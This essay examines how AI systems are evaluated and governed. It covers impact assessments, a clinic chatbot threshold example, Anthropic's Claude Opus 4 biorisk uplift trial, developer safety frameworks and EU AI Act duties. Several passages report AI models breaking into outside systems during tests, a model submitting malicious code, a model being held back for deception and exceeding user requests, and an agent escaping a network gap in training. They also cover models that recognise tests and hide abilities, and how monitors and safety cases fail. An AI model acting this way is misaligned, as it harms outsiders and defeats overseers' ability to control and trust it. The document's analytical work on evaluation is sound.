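A better reason for separating them is that much of an impact assessment is a forecast. The estimate of ten extra visits a day depends on guesses about how often the chatbot will be too cautious and how many patients will follow its advice. Tests involve some forecasting too, since the clinic cares about future replies, not the 3,000 its engineer checked. But the engineer can calculate the sampling error, at least if the test messages resemble real ones, and nobody has a comparable formula for the error in a forecast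 about the emergency department on a Saturday night. A strictly empirical definition of evaluation would therefore exclude the clinic's estimate but include a count of actual visits a year later.

The other serious reason is political. A patient who gets good advice at three in the morning may think ten needless visits a day are acceptable, while an emergency nurse may not. More data wouldn't settle their disagreement. Scriven would reply that every evaluation needs value premises, including one that ends in a benchmark score. That is true, but people who will live with a system's effects have a much better claim to a say in those premises than most people have to a say in an exam's answer key. This is why consultation is one of the steps in an impact assessment.

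An impact assessment seems best understood as a larger procedure that includes an evaluation. Estimating effects and comparing them with stated criteria is evaluation in the broad sense, provided that assessors document how they did it. In the rest of the procedure, the organisation uses the results to consult people, reduce harm and approve the system. It would help if assessors marked each effect as measured or forecast, because readers can't otherwise tell which numbers come from observation.

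Canada's score determines how much scrutiny a project needs, and a department can calculate it without running the system. A score of 48% is therefore not a measure of how many applicants the system harms or how often it is right. The directive requires bias tests and later monitoring as separate duties. If a department announced that its system had been "evaluated at Level II", it would be technically right under a broad definition of evaluation, but most readers would misunderstand the claim.

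Officials who must complete these documents have the same difficulty. After a pilot of an assessment for algorithms and fundamental rights, a report from the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended clarifying how the assessment related to other impact assessments and to risk, compliance and conformity assessments. It also recommended wider use of the assessment and more sharing between municipalities that use the same algorithms.

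### What developers leave to outsiders

Anyone who assesses a product built on a large model depends on what the model's developer has published. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them produced entirely by third parties. The researchers scored each for detail on seven subjects. A score of 0 meant nothing on the subject, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail for readers to understand the result. They also interviewed ten people who worked for developers.

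| Subject | Developers' release reports with nothing on it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

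Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 for detail, against 2.64 for third parties. Part of this gap arises because the researchers gave developers a zero for any subject they published nothing on, such as privacy, but didn't count such omissions by third parties. If we count only the subjects that a release report mentioned, the developers' average rises to about 1.7, which is still well below 2.64, so third parties do seem to explain their results more fully. The researchers also accepted only peer-reviewed papers from their search for third-party studies, which probably raised the third-party average.

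Reporting on the environment has declined the most. Models released in the middle of 2022 averaged 2 or more, and those released in the first three quarters of 2025 averaged less than 0.3. One interviewee said the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies left it out. Reports on bias also became less detailed, but the decline was less steady and partly reversed in the third quarter of 2025. Another interviewee said companies often run such evaluations only if they help sell the product or "if regulation forces us".

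Outsiders can't fill all these gaps. A university can test a model for stereotypes by sending it prompts, but can't find out how much electricity training used or what the moderators earned. A clinic that wanted to include these effects in its assessment would have to ask the vendor, which would have to ask the developer.

The study is narrower than its title suggests. It covers properties that researchers can examine without a particular use in mind, and leaves out effects on trust, inequality and jobs. It also scores how much detail a report contains, not the quality of the work, so a developer could get a 3 for fully describing a badly designed bias test.

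### Paperwork, and who defines the harm

Critics worry that organisations complete impact assessments after they have already decided what to do. The Scottish Government's literature review *Impact assessment in governments* found several studies that identified late timing as a problem. In one, some results of health impact assessments never reached the decision-makers because the assessors hadn't finished in time. The review found that studies seldom recorded when assessments took place, so we can't tell from it how common late assessments are.

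Publication has also been patchy. By about 2024, some five years after Canada introduced its directive, the public could read only 18 assessments, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. In November 2025 the government released a register of 409 AI systems. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the count of 18 is older and many systems in the register make no administrative decisions and so need no assessment.

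Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, studied all 409 entries in the register. They found that the entries described what the systems could do and who had developed them, but contained little about staff discretion and training or how staff dealt with uncertain results. They warned that such documents could become a "performative compliance exercise". Their evidence comes from the register's brief entries, not the much longer assessments, but it shows how a government can publish a lot about its AI without giving people what they need to challenge a decision.

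A deeper criticism is that the assessor decides what counts as harm. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a company that requires its face recognition to be no more than 10% less accurate for young Black women than for older white men. The company can measure this and report that it has met its target. The number doesn't include the distress of someone the software keeps failing to recognise, or the money they may lose as a result. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) uses the phrase "co-construction of impacts", which fits here because people partly create an impact, in this sense, by choosing what to count.

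Defenders reply that people can still use an imperfect assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* draws on a trial of impact assessments in British health care and calls them a useful way to establish accountability. The institute helped run that trial, so it isn't neutral. A more independent sign that assessments are useful comes from a report republished by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. It describes a Canadian immigration and refugee lawyer who reads assessments to understand how algorithms affect clients' cases, which is possible only because the assessments are published.

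None of this shows that assessments lead to better treatment of the people they are supposed to protect. Good evidence would require comparing similar projects with and without an assessment, or at least recording what each department changed because of one. Canada could record these changes with little extra work. Its departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, but they only have to publish the final version. If they published both, anyone could see which answers had changed, though not always why.

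### Turning impact into a score

The *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* tests how models behave instead of using a questionnaire. It combines material from 26 benchmarks into 809 measures of psychological, physical and social effects. In assessing help with learning, for instance, it counts guiding a student towards an answer as good behaviour and simply doing the homework as bad. The simulated conversations work out at three per combination of measure, model and age group.

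This has clear advantages over a form that a vendor or department completes about its own product. Outsiders can read the conversations, and the developers can repeat the exercise when a new model comes out. They also invite clinicians, teachers and others to propose measures if they give evidence that the behaviour matters. That partly answers the complaint about who defines harm, though the proposals still have to fit the format.

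Experts disagreed with the automated judge in about one in six of the cases they reviewed, so small differences between models may mean little. More importantly, a benchmark like this can find only the harms that someone has already written down as measures, and only if they appear in a conversation. It would miss an overcrowded emergency department, for example, because no transcript would show it. ImpactBench's developers also ask where appropriate affirmation ends and harmful flattery begins. They can choose an answer to produce a score, but that won't resolve the disagreement over where the line belongs.

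They want to summarise the results in "AI nutrition labels". A nutrition label gives the amount of sugar in a biscuit, but the biscuit's effect on someone's health also depends on how many they eat and whether they have diabetes. The clinic could similarly use an ImpactBench score as a starting point when estimating effects on its own patients.

### When the test itself has an impact

Impact assessments normally cover systems that people are about to use, not earlier tests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* exempts research and experiments to avoid burdening researchers or discouraging exploration. A pilot whose results contribute to decisions about real clients is not exempt. This division is sensible as long as the test environment is really separate from the outside world.

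Two AI tests reported in 2026 were supposed to produce evidence about risk but also exposed outsiders to it. In August, METR published an investigation of AI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model had submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's own tests.

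Before a risky test, evaluators could write a short impact assessment that records who would be exposed if containment failed, how to warn them, and who has the authority to stop the test. Most tests, such as a benchmark of exam questions, don't need one. But the clinic might if its testers try the chatbot while it is connected to the real appointment book, because every emergency they invent could take a slot from a patient who needs it. Using a dummy calendar would prevent that.

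## How does a test result become a decision against a threshold?

Whoever has the authority to stop a test or hold back a product needs to know which results should make them do it. Organisations set thresholds for this beforehand, when nobody has a disappointing result to explain away. The clinic's threshold, for example, is that at most one in 200 true emergencies is sent home.

Even a rule this simple can lead to two different decisions. Suppose testers send the chatbot 600 realistic messages from people who need an ambulance, and it tells one of them to stay at home. The observed failure rate is one in 600, well within the limit, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about one in 127, which exceeds it. The board has to say whether its rule applies to the observed rate or the upper bound, preferably before the test. If it applies to the upper bound, the testers need about 950 messages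 with no more than one failure.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Capability thresholds are defined by what a model can do, and risk thresholds by the likelihood and severity of a harm. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds because they can test a model today but can't count attacks that nobody has attempted yet.

Some invented figures show how risk can change even when a model's capabilities stay the same. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a type of attack, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success, so about one attack succeeds per century. A model that made every attempt 2.5 times as likely to succeed would raise this to one every 40 years. If safeguards blocked 90% of the model's help, the rate would be about one every 87 years. With 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100, all these risks would be ten times as high.

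A full risk threshold therefore needs a probability as well as a severity. OpenAI defines systemic risk by scenarios in which a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in one incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. That definition sets a severity, but someone still has to decide how small the chance of such an incident must be.

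Several steps connect a test of capability to a decision about risk. Anthropic published unusually many of these steps in its May 2025 system card (the report a developer issues with a model) for Claude Opus 4.

| Step | The clinic's chatbot | Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Someone having a heart attack follows advice to stay at home | Someone with a basic science education uses the model to plan an attack |
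| Measurable sign | The share of emergencies sent home | How much better people plan with the model than without it |
| Test | 600 emergency messages | A trial with groups of 8 to 10 people |
| Margin for error | The upper bound has to be below one in 200 | A cautious lower mark, well below the level that would signal significant extra risk |
| Safeguards | A nurse phones back anyone who mentions chest pain | Measures against misuse for weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model |
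| Remaining risk | Emergencies that both the chatbot and the nurse miss | Misuse that gets past the safeguards |
| Decision | Switch the chatbot on or leave it off | Release the model with stricter safeguards |

The connection between the sign a test measures and the real-world scenario is often the weakest. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in a trial translates to the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. Suppose an attempt has three independent steps, and a model raises the chance of completing each one from 25% to 63%. The chance of completing all three then rises from about 1.6% to 25%, or sixteenfold. But if the real obstacle is laboratory skill that a chatbot can't teach, the chance of success may hardly change. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), published a few weeks after the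 release, examines this problem.

### Claude Opus 4: below the mark, but too close

A model would cross Anthropic's capability threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In Anthropic's trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

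The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same release, averaged 42%. Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. It had judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would increase it significantly.

Opus 4 was therefore below even the lower mark, and every participant had made critical errors. Anthropic still considered the result too close to rule out the danger. As a precaution, it released Opus 4 under its stricter safeguards, ASL-3 ("AI Safety Level 3"), without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called this the first real test of the company's policy.

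A result below the mark wasn't enough because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version then in force, allowed a release under the existing safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. It also allowed the release of a model that had crossed a threshold, once the stricter safeguards were in place. Opus 4 fitted neither case exactly, so Anthropic treated it as though it had crossed a threshold.

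The other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would have counted as ruling the danger out and one above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. A test with images was no longer useful because even an older Claude model exceeded the experts' average of 22.1%. Deloitte's red-teamers had no fixed threshold and gave a written opinion, which noted substantially higher risk in parts of the process. Anthropic had to use its judgement to weigh these results.

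Anthropic applied its threshold a little unevenly. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, in the middle zone that called for more evaluation, and Anthropic said the model remained below the mark for ruling the danger in. For Opus 4, Anthropic considered whether it could rule the danger out. There was other evidence for treating Sonnet 4 more leniently, including Deloitte's finding that the model performed much like its predecessor. But "we couldn't rule it out" and "we couldn't rule it in" are different standards, and a developer that can choose between them after seeing the results has a lot of freedom.

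### When the interval straddles the mark

Anthropic gave the averages as 25% ± 13%, 63% ± 13% and 42% ± 11%, but didn't define "±" in its account of the trial. It could mean the spread between individual participants, a 95% margin on each average, or a standard error. Assuming nine people in each group, these are the approximate 95% intervals for the uplift.

| Meaning of "±" | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
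|---|---|---|
| Spread between participants (standard deviation) | 1.8 to 3.6 times | 1.2 to 2.5 times |
| 95% margin on each average | 1.4 to 4.4 times | 0.9 to 3.0 times |
| Standard error of each average | 0.8 to 7.6 times | 0.5 to 5.3 times |

Whatever "±" means here, the interval for Opus 4 includes 2.8, so the trial couldn't show that the true uplift was below the lower mark. Anthropic was right not to rely on the 2.53 result. The interval for Sonnet 4 stays below 2.8 only if "±" means the spread between participants. Otherwise, the trial alone didn't show that Sonnet 4's true uplift was below the mark either.

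The decision depends on the rule the company uses. A company that went by the estimate alone would have released Opus 4 with ordinary safeguards, because 2.53 is less than 2.8. One that required the whole interval to be below the threshold would have applied stricter safeguards. One that applied stricter safeguards only when the whole interval was above the threshold would have used ordinary ones.

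These rules also give developers different incentives. A developer that has to prove its model is below the threshold has a reason to fund a larger trial, because a small one counts against it. If someone has to prove instead that the model is above the threshold, a small trial suits the developer, because nine people per group can prove very little. If the estimate had stayed at 2.53, bringing the upper end of the interval below 2.8 would have taken about 120 people per group on the first reading of "±" and about 270 on the second.

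No result could have reached the upper mark of 5 times the control score. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from the group with Claude would have scored only 4 times as high. Anthropic's alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means the difference between the averages, which could be at most 0.75. A ratio also depends heavily on how well the control group happens to do. If it had averaged 15%, the same 63% from the group with Claude would have counted as 4.2 times. Anyone setting such a mark should check that the test can produce results on both sides of it.

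### Why "it can't" takes more evidence than "it can"

As with the clinic's red teaming, one success proves that a model can do something, but even a hundred failures don't rule it out. Someone more skilled might succeed with the same model by using different prompts, other tools or more time.

OpenAI's tests of a model called Astra illustrate the difference. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet Critical, the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that it did. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into attacks without human direction. If Astra's attacks had failed throughout those two weeks, that would have been only weak evidence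 that it did not meet the threshold.

Anthropic's system card describes "rule-in" tests, which show that a model has crossed a threshold, as much harder to run than "rule-out" tests, which show that it hasn't. The difficulty comes from what the threshold requires. One success is enough to show that a model can exploit a particular flaw, but showing that it significantly helps novices requires a trial with people. Rule-out tests are easier because a model that fails an easy component of a task probably can't do the whole task. That inference holds only if the testers did all they could to get the model's best performance.

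Elicitation means drawing out a model's full abilities, and doing it poorly makes the model look safer than it is. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers commonly state that they intend to avoid underestimating their models. The Opus 4 tests show how easily this can happen. The model averaged 45% on a set of difficult biology questions, but scored 81% when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average, reasoning that an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. That is sensible for these questions, but an attacker who could check the answers would get much more out of the model.

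Removing a model's safeguards doesn't guarantee that tests will elicit its full ability either. Anthropic tested versions without safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide any ability, yet the finished models scored higher than those versions on one of the virology tasks. A team that tested only the versions without safeguards, expecting them to be the most dangerous, would have underestimated the finished models on that task.

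A model may also recognise that it is being tested, perhaps because the task is oddly tidy or the company in it doesn't exist. It might then behave better than usual or hide an ability. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 3%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 95% of tests, they will measure 0.25% and may wrongly conclude that it is much safer.

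Evaluators can read a model's written reasoning for signs of this, but the method is getting weaker. *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, which reports that Astra can do harder tasks than earlier models without visible reasoning and was generally harder to monitor in ordinary tests. If a model writes down less of the reasoning that leads to its actions, evaluators can take less reassurance from finding no mention of a test.

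When a model can recognize tests, its good results become harder to trust than its bad ones. Deception by a model that suspects it is being watched is still worrying, but if the model behaves perfectly, evaluators can't tell whether it would do so unobserved. Making tests out of real work can partly remedy this. Before staff use a new model outside a sealed research environment, OpenAI replays records from its programming tool Codex and measures how the model tends to behave, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before public release, it also reviews the alarms that the model set off during that internal use.

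### Tiers in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must decide in advance how it will judge whether a "systemic" risk is acceptable and explain why its method is appropriate.

The main method is a series of risk tiers, each describing model capabilities. Signatories may also include the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Signatories must use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

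For cyberattacks, a company might put a model in tier 1 if it can explain known flaws, in tier 2 if it can turn a known flaw into a working attack, and in tier 3 if it can break into well-protected systems unaided. It could then decide that a tier 2 model is acceptable as long as certain safeguards are in place. These tiers are an invented example, and the Code leaves companies to define their own.

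Signatories also have to allow a safety margin. It should reflect what could go wrong with the assessment, such as weak elicitation, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people get around. If a signatory can't judge the risk acceptable with that margin, it must not go ahead. It may add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withdraw it.

An assessment can also go out of date, so the company must update it when there is reason to think its justification no longer holds, for example after further training, access to new tools or a serious incident. For its most capable models, the company must generally report again at least every six months. The clinic could likewise repeat its test of 600 emergency messages whenever the vendor changes the model, and after any patient comes to harm.

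The Code thus gives companies' thresholds a common form but doesn't set their level. Two companies that sign it could test equally capable models and place them in different tiers. The EU's AI Office can at least read the companies' reasons, but most outsiders can't.

### The developers' frameworks in late 2026

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. Critical capabilities also require safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. This is reasonable, because a model that can break into well-protected systems could do so from inside the company.

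OpenAI can release a model even if it crosses the Critical threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra meets that threshold for cybersecurity and is available to customers. It is also OpenAI's first released model to reach High for AI self-improvement, a level that OpenAI, as quoted by ptd, compares to giving each of its researchers an extra, highly capable research engineer, relative to 2024. A threshold in this framework therefore determines which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments", so readers can at least see which results counted.

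OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for EU and California rules. It covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, where the risk is that they get around human oversight.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and by July it had reached version 3.4. The policy (Anthropic, 2026) contains recommendations for the industry, a roadmap of the company's own safety work, and rules for publishing Risk Reports. In an early example of such a report, Anthropic (2025) gave evidence and arguments about whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users' work, and published reviews by an internal team and by METR.

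The newer system still uses thresholds. Anthropic wrote that it treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to novel ones. Anthropic judged that the model's risk in this area was no higher than that of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and applied the ASL-3 protections it was already using for Claude Opus 4.8. Comparing a model with an earlier one saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over.

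A developer that expects a model to cross a threshold soon can treat it as having done so and put the safeguards in place without waiting for proof. OpenAI took a similar approach in December 2025, when it began planning as though new models could pose a high risk, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*. The drawback is that readers learn less about what the model can do, because the developer no longer has to find out.

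### A model that missed the bar, and the case for safety

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held the model back because it showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

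Both reasons concern what the model tends to do. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches the intentions of its developer and users. Stronger filters against dangerous requests would do little to stop a model from misleading ordinary users. The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned product because of a test. Outsiders can't tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was or how far OpenAI's other models had exceeded it.

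On the same day, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as something the company is still working towards. OpenAI doubts that safety cases can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

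A safety case for a training run might rest on three claims: the model can't reach the internet, monitors will notice if it does, and staff can stop it before it causes harm. Each claim needs its own evidence, but one incident can test all three. On 20 September, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's network settings. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before the work stopped. The first claim was false and the second held up fairly well. Whether the third held depends on how much harm an agent can do in that time.

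OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but somebody still has to decide to give the order. A good safety case would include both the time to decide and the time to cut off the output.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company combines alignment, sealed environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring, from training to public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release to customers. The reviewers examine the safeguards as well as the model. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm.

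It is easy to overestimate how much protection extra safeguards add. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, and they fail independently, together they miss one in 100. If the same kinds of disguised action get past both, they may still miss nearly one in ten. A safety case that multiplies the failure rates needs evidence that the failures are independent.

### Vague, self-set and movable

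These frameworks contain plenty of vague wording, so people may disagree in good faith about when a model "significantly" helps a novice or when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The usual defense is that nobody knows enough to set reliable numbers. Anthropic's experience partly supports this, because an old model had already passed its 22.1% mark and no model could have reached its 5-times mark. Still, a company can keep a general threshold in its policy and publish exact marks for each test before running it. Anthropic understandably keeps some of its marks for weapons tests secret, but it shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners.

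Developers also write the thresholds, run most of the tests and judge the results. Some accept the criticism of this arrangement. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, concedes that leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" and calls for mandatory national requirements with independent assessment. In April 2026, Anthropic voluntarily gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This helps, although reviewers who depend on a company for access are in a weaker position than inspectors with a legal right to it.

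The sharpest dispute is over changing the thresholds. In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to release certain models until it had safety measures that could constrain them. Anthropic (2026) presented the February rewrite of its policy as a way to keep what had worked and correct shortcomings. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is milder, arguing that being honest about constraints is, on balance, better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

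OpenAI is also rewriting its safety rules. After one of its unreleased models broke into outside systems during a test, the company admitted that the rules were outdated, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

A company should be able to move a threshold because it has learned something, but not because its next model is about to fail. Outsiders could better judge which reason applied if every revision listed the models that would have received a different decision under the new rules, and if changes never applied to a model that had already begun its final tests.

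### Who decides?

People who see the decision as part of evaluation can point out that evaluation always ends in a judgement, and that a test without a conclusion is only a measurement. They also worry that if evaluators hand over mixed results without a conclusion, executives who want to launch the product will interpret the results themselves, usually favourably.

The opposing view is that the decision to release a model depends on much that evaluators don't study, such as the model's benefits, what competitors already offer and how much risk the public should bear. Evaluators usually have no authority over these matters and aren't accountable for the result. OpenAI's framework separates the roles. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

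The Opus 4 case supports separating the finding from the decision. Another team could check the finding, "We can't rule out that this model has crossed the threshold", by repeating the trial. The decision was to release the model with stricter safeguards, but a different company could have accepted the same finding and waited for a larger trial. An exact rule can make the decision nearly automatic, but someone accountable still has to adopt the rule.

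Evaluators should still do more than hand over scores. They can state whether the evidence shows that the target is below the threshold, shows that it is above, or is inconclusive, and they can do this before they know which answer the leadership wants. The clinic's testers, who saw one failure in 600, would report that they couldn't show that the chatbot met the limit of one in 200. The board might switch it on anyway, perhaps because the phone line it replaces is worse. The board should then record in its minutes that it accepted a risk the test hadn't ruled out, not that the chatbot had passed.

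## What changes in law when one word is used and not another?

In law, the choice of word can determine who has to do an evaluation, what they have to examine and who checks it. The EU AI Act has separate rules for "testing", "conformity assessment", "impact assessment" and "model evaluation", and doing one of these doesn't fulfil a duty to do another.

A label can also determine whether the rules apply at all. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the term "safety component". Lifts and some other products already need a safety check before sale, often by an outside body. An AI component in such a product can count as "high-risk", and so have to meet strict requirements, if it is a safety component. Under the amendment, the term covers software that stops lift doors closing on someone, but not software that only shortens the wait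 for a lift. A company can't avoid the requirements just by calling a component a convenience, because a component whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component.

Sometimes the label affects whether a test is legal. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The amendment's preamble allows for legitimate "red-teaming and evaluation activities" that check compliance with the ban, where national law provides a defence. A tester would need to be able to show that the purpose was to check compliance.

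### Four duties in the AI Act

The Act calls the company that puts an AI system on the market the "provider" and an organisation that uses the system a "deployer". The Act's four main duties to evaluate AI fall on different organisations.

| Duty | Who must act | On what | When | Who checks | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing (Article 9) | The provider | A high-risk system | During development, and always before sale | Whoever carries out the conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
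| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | The provider | The system, its documents and the provider's quality management | Before sale, and again after a substantial change | The provider itself or an approved outside body | In practice, the same dates |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and certain other deployers | Their own planned use of a high-risk system | Before first use | The deployer, which reports the results to a national authority | 2 December 2027 |
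| Model evaluation (Article 55) | The provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | The model | Especially before first release | The EU's AI Office | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |

High-risk systems have two dates because the Act has two lists of them. The rules for sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027. Article 43 kept its original date, but the amendment delayed both the requirements that the assessment covers and the provider's duty to have a system assessed.

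Missing standards were one reason for the delay. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without a standard, the company has to work out for itself what the requirements mean.

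The duties also set different kinds of criteria. Article 9 requires metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose, so the provider chooses the pass mark. A conformity assessment ends in a yes or no. In an impact assessment, which has no pass mark, the deployer describes how it will use the system, whom this could harm, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. Article 55 requires evaluation that reflects the "state of the art", including adversarial testing, and leaves thresholds to documents such as the Code of Practice, which uses risk tiers.

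### One model on its way to a hospital

Suppose an American company trains a very capable general-purpose model. The clinic's vendor uses it in a product that ranks patients arriving at an emergency department, and a public hospital in Portugal buys the product. The Act covers the American company because it offers the model in the EU. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, includes the rule that this applies wherever the provider is located.

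The American company must evaluate the model for systemic risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. Even a thorough evaluation of these risks might not show whether the model recognises a heart attack.

The vendor is the provider of a high-risk system, so it has to choose metrics and thresholds and test the product against them. For example, it might allow the product to rank at most one in 200 true emergencies as not urgent. The product is on both of the Act's lists, because emergency triage is a sensitive use and software like this normally counts as a medical device. Under the amendment, the vendor of such a product follows the medical-device procedure, usually with an outside assessor. If the product had been only on the list of uses, the vendor could have done the assessment itself, because only biometric systems on that list can require an outside assessor. The amendment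 doesn't expressly settle which of the two dates applies to a product on both lists, so a cautious vendor would prepare for the earlier one.

As the deployer, the hospital must carry out the impact assessment. According to the introduction to a reprint of the original Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the rule covers public authorities and anyone who uses high-risk AI to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices. The amendment lets the hospital reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment, and the AI Office is to supply a questionnaire. This saves work, but an assessment mainly about patients' data may contain little about a patient who waits too long.

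If the vendor sells its first copy just before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them, as long as it makes no significant change. A private hospital could use that product indefinitely without the Act's high-risk duties. For systems intended for public authorities, vendors and users must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

Evidence can get lost at each step. Under the amendment, the vendor and the American company must agree in writing on what information and technical access the vendor needs, and either can be fined for failing to do so. The law doesn't list what the agreement must contain. A sensible vendor would ask to be told before the model changes.

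If the hospital instead buys an ordinary office chatbot and uses it for triage, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the testing and the conformity assessment. The chatbot's original provider normally has to hand over technical documents, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for "testing and validation". But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave the hospital with all of a provider's duties but little of the evidence it needs to meet them.

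Even "validation" could cause trouble. The Act's data rules use the word in its machine-learning sense, but a hospital that asks for access to validate a product more likely wants to try it on patients like its own.

The hospital gets the vendor's product with a declaration of conformity and instructions that include accuracy figures. The full technical file is for the assessor and the authorities. The declaration doesn't show by how much the product passed, or whether any test cases were in Portuguese. None of the four duties requires anyone to find out whether patients get better care with the product than without it. Medical-device law requires a clinical evaluation, but the evaluation doesn't have to include a randomised comparison.

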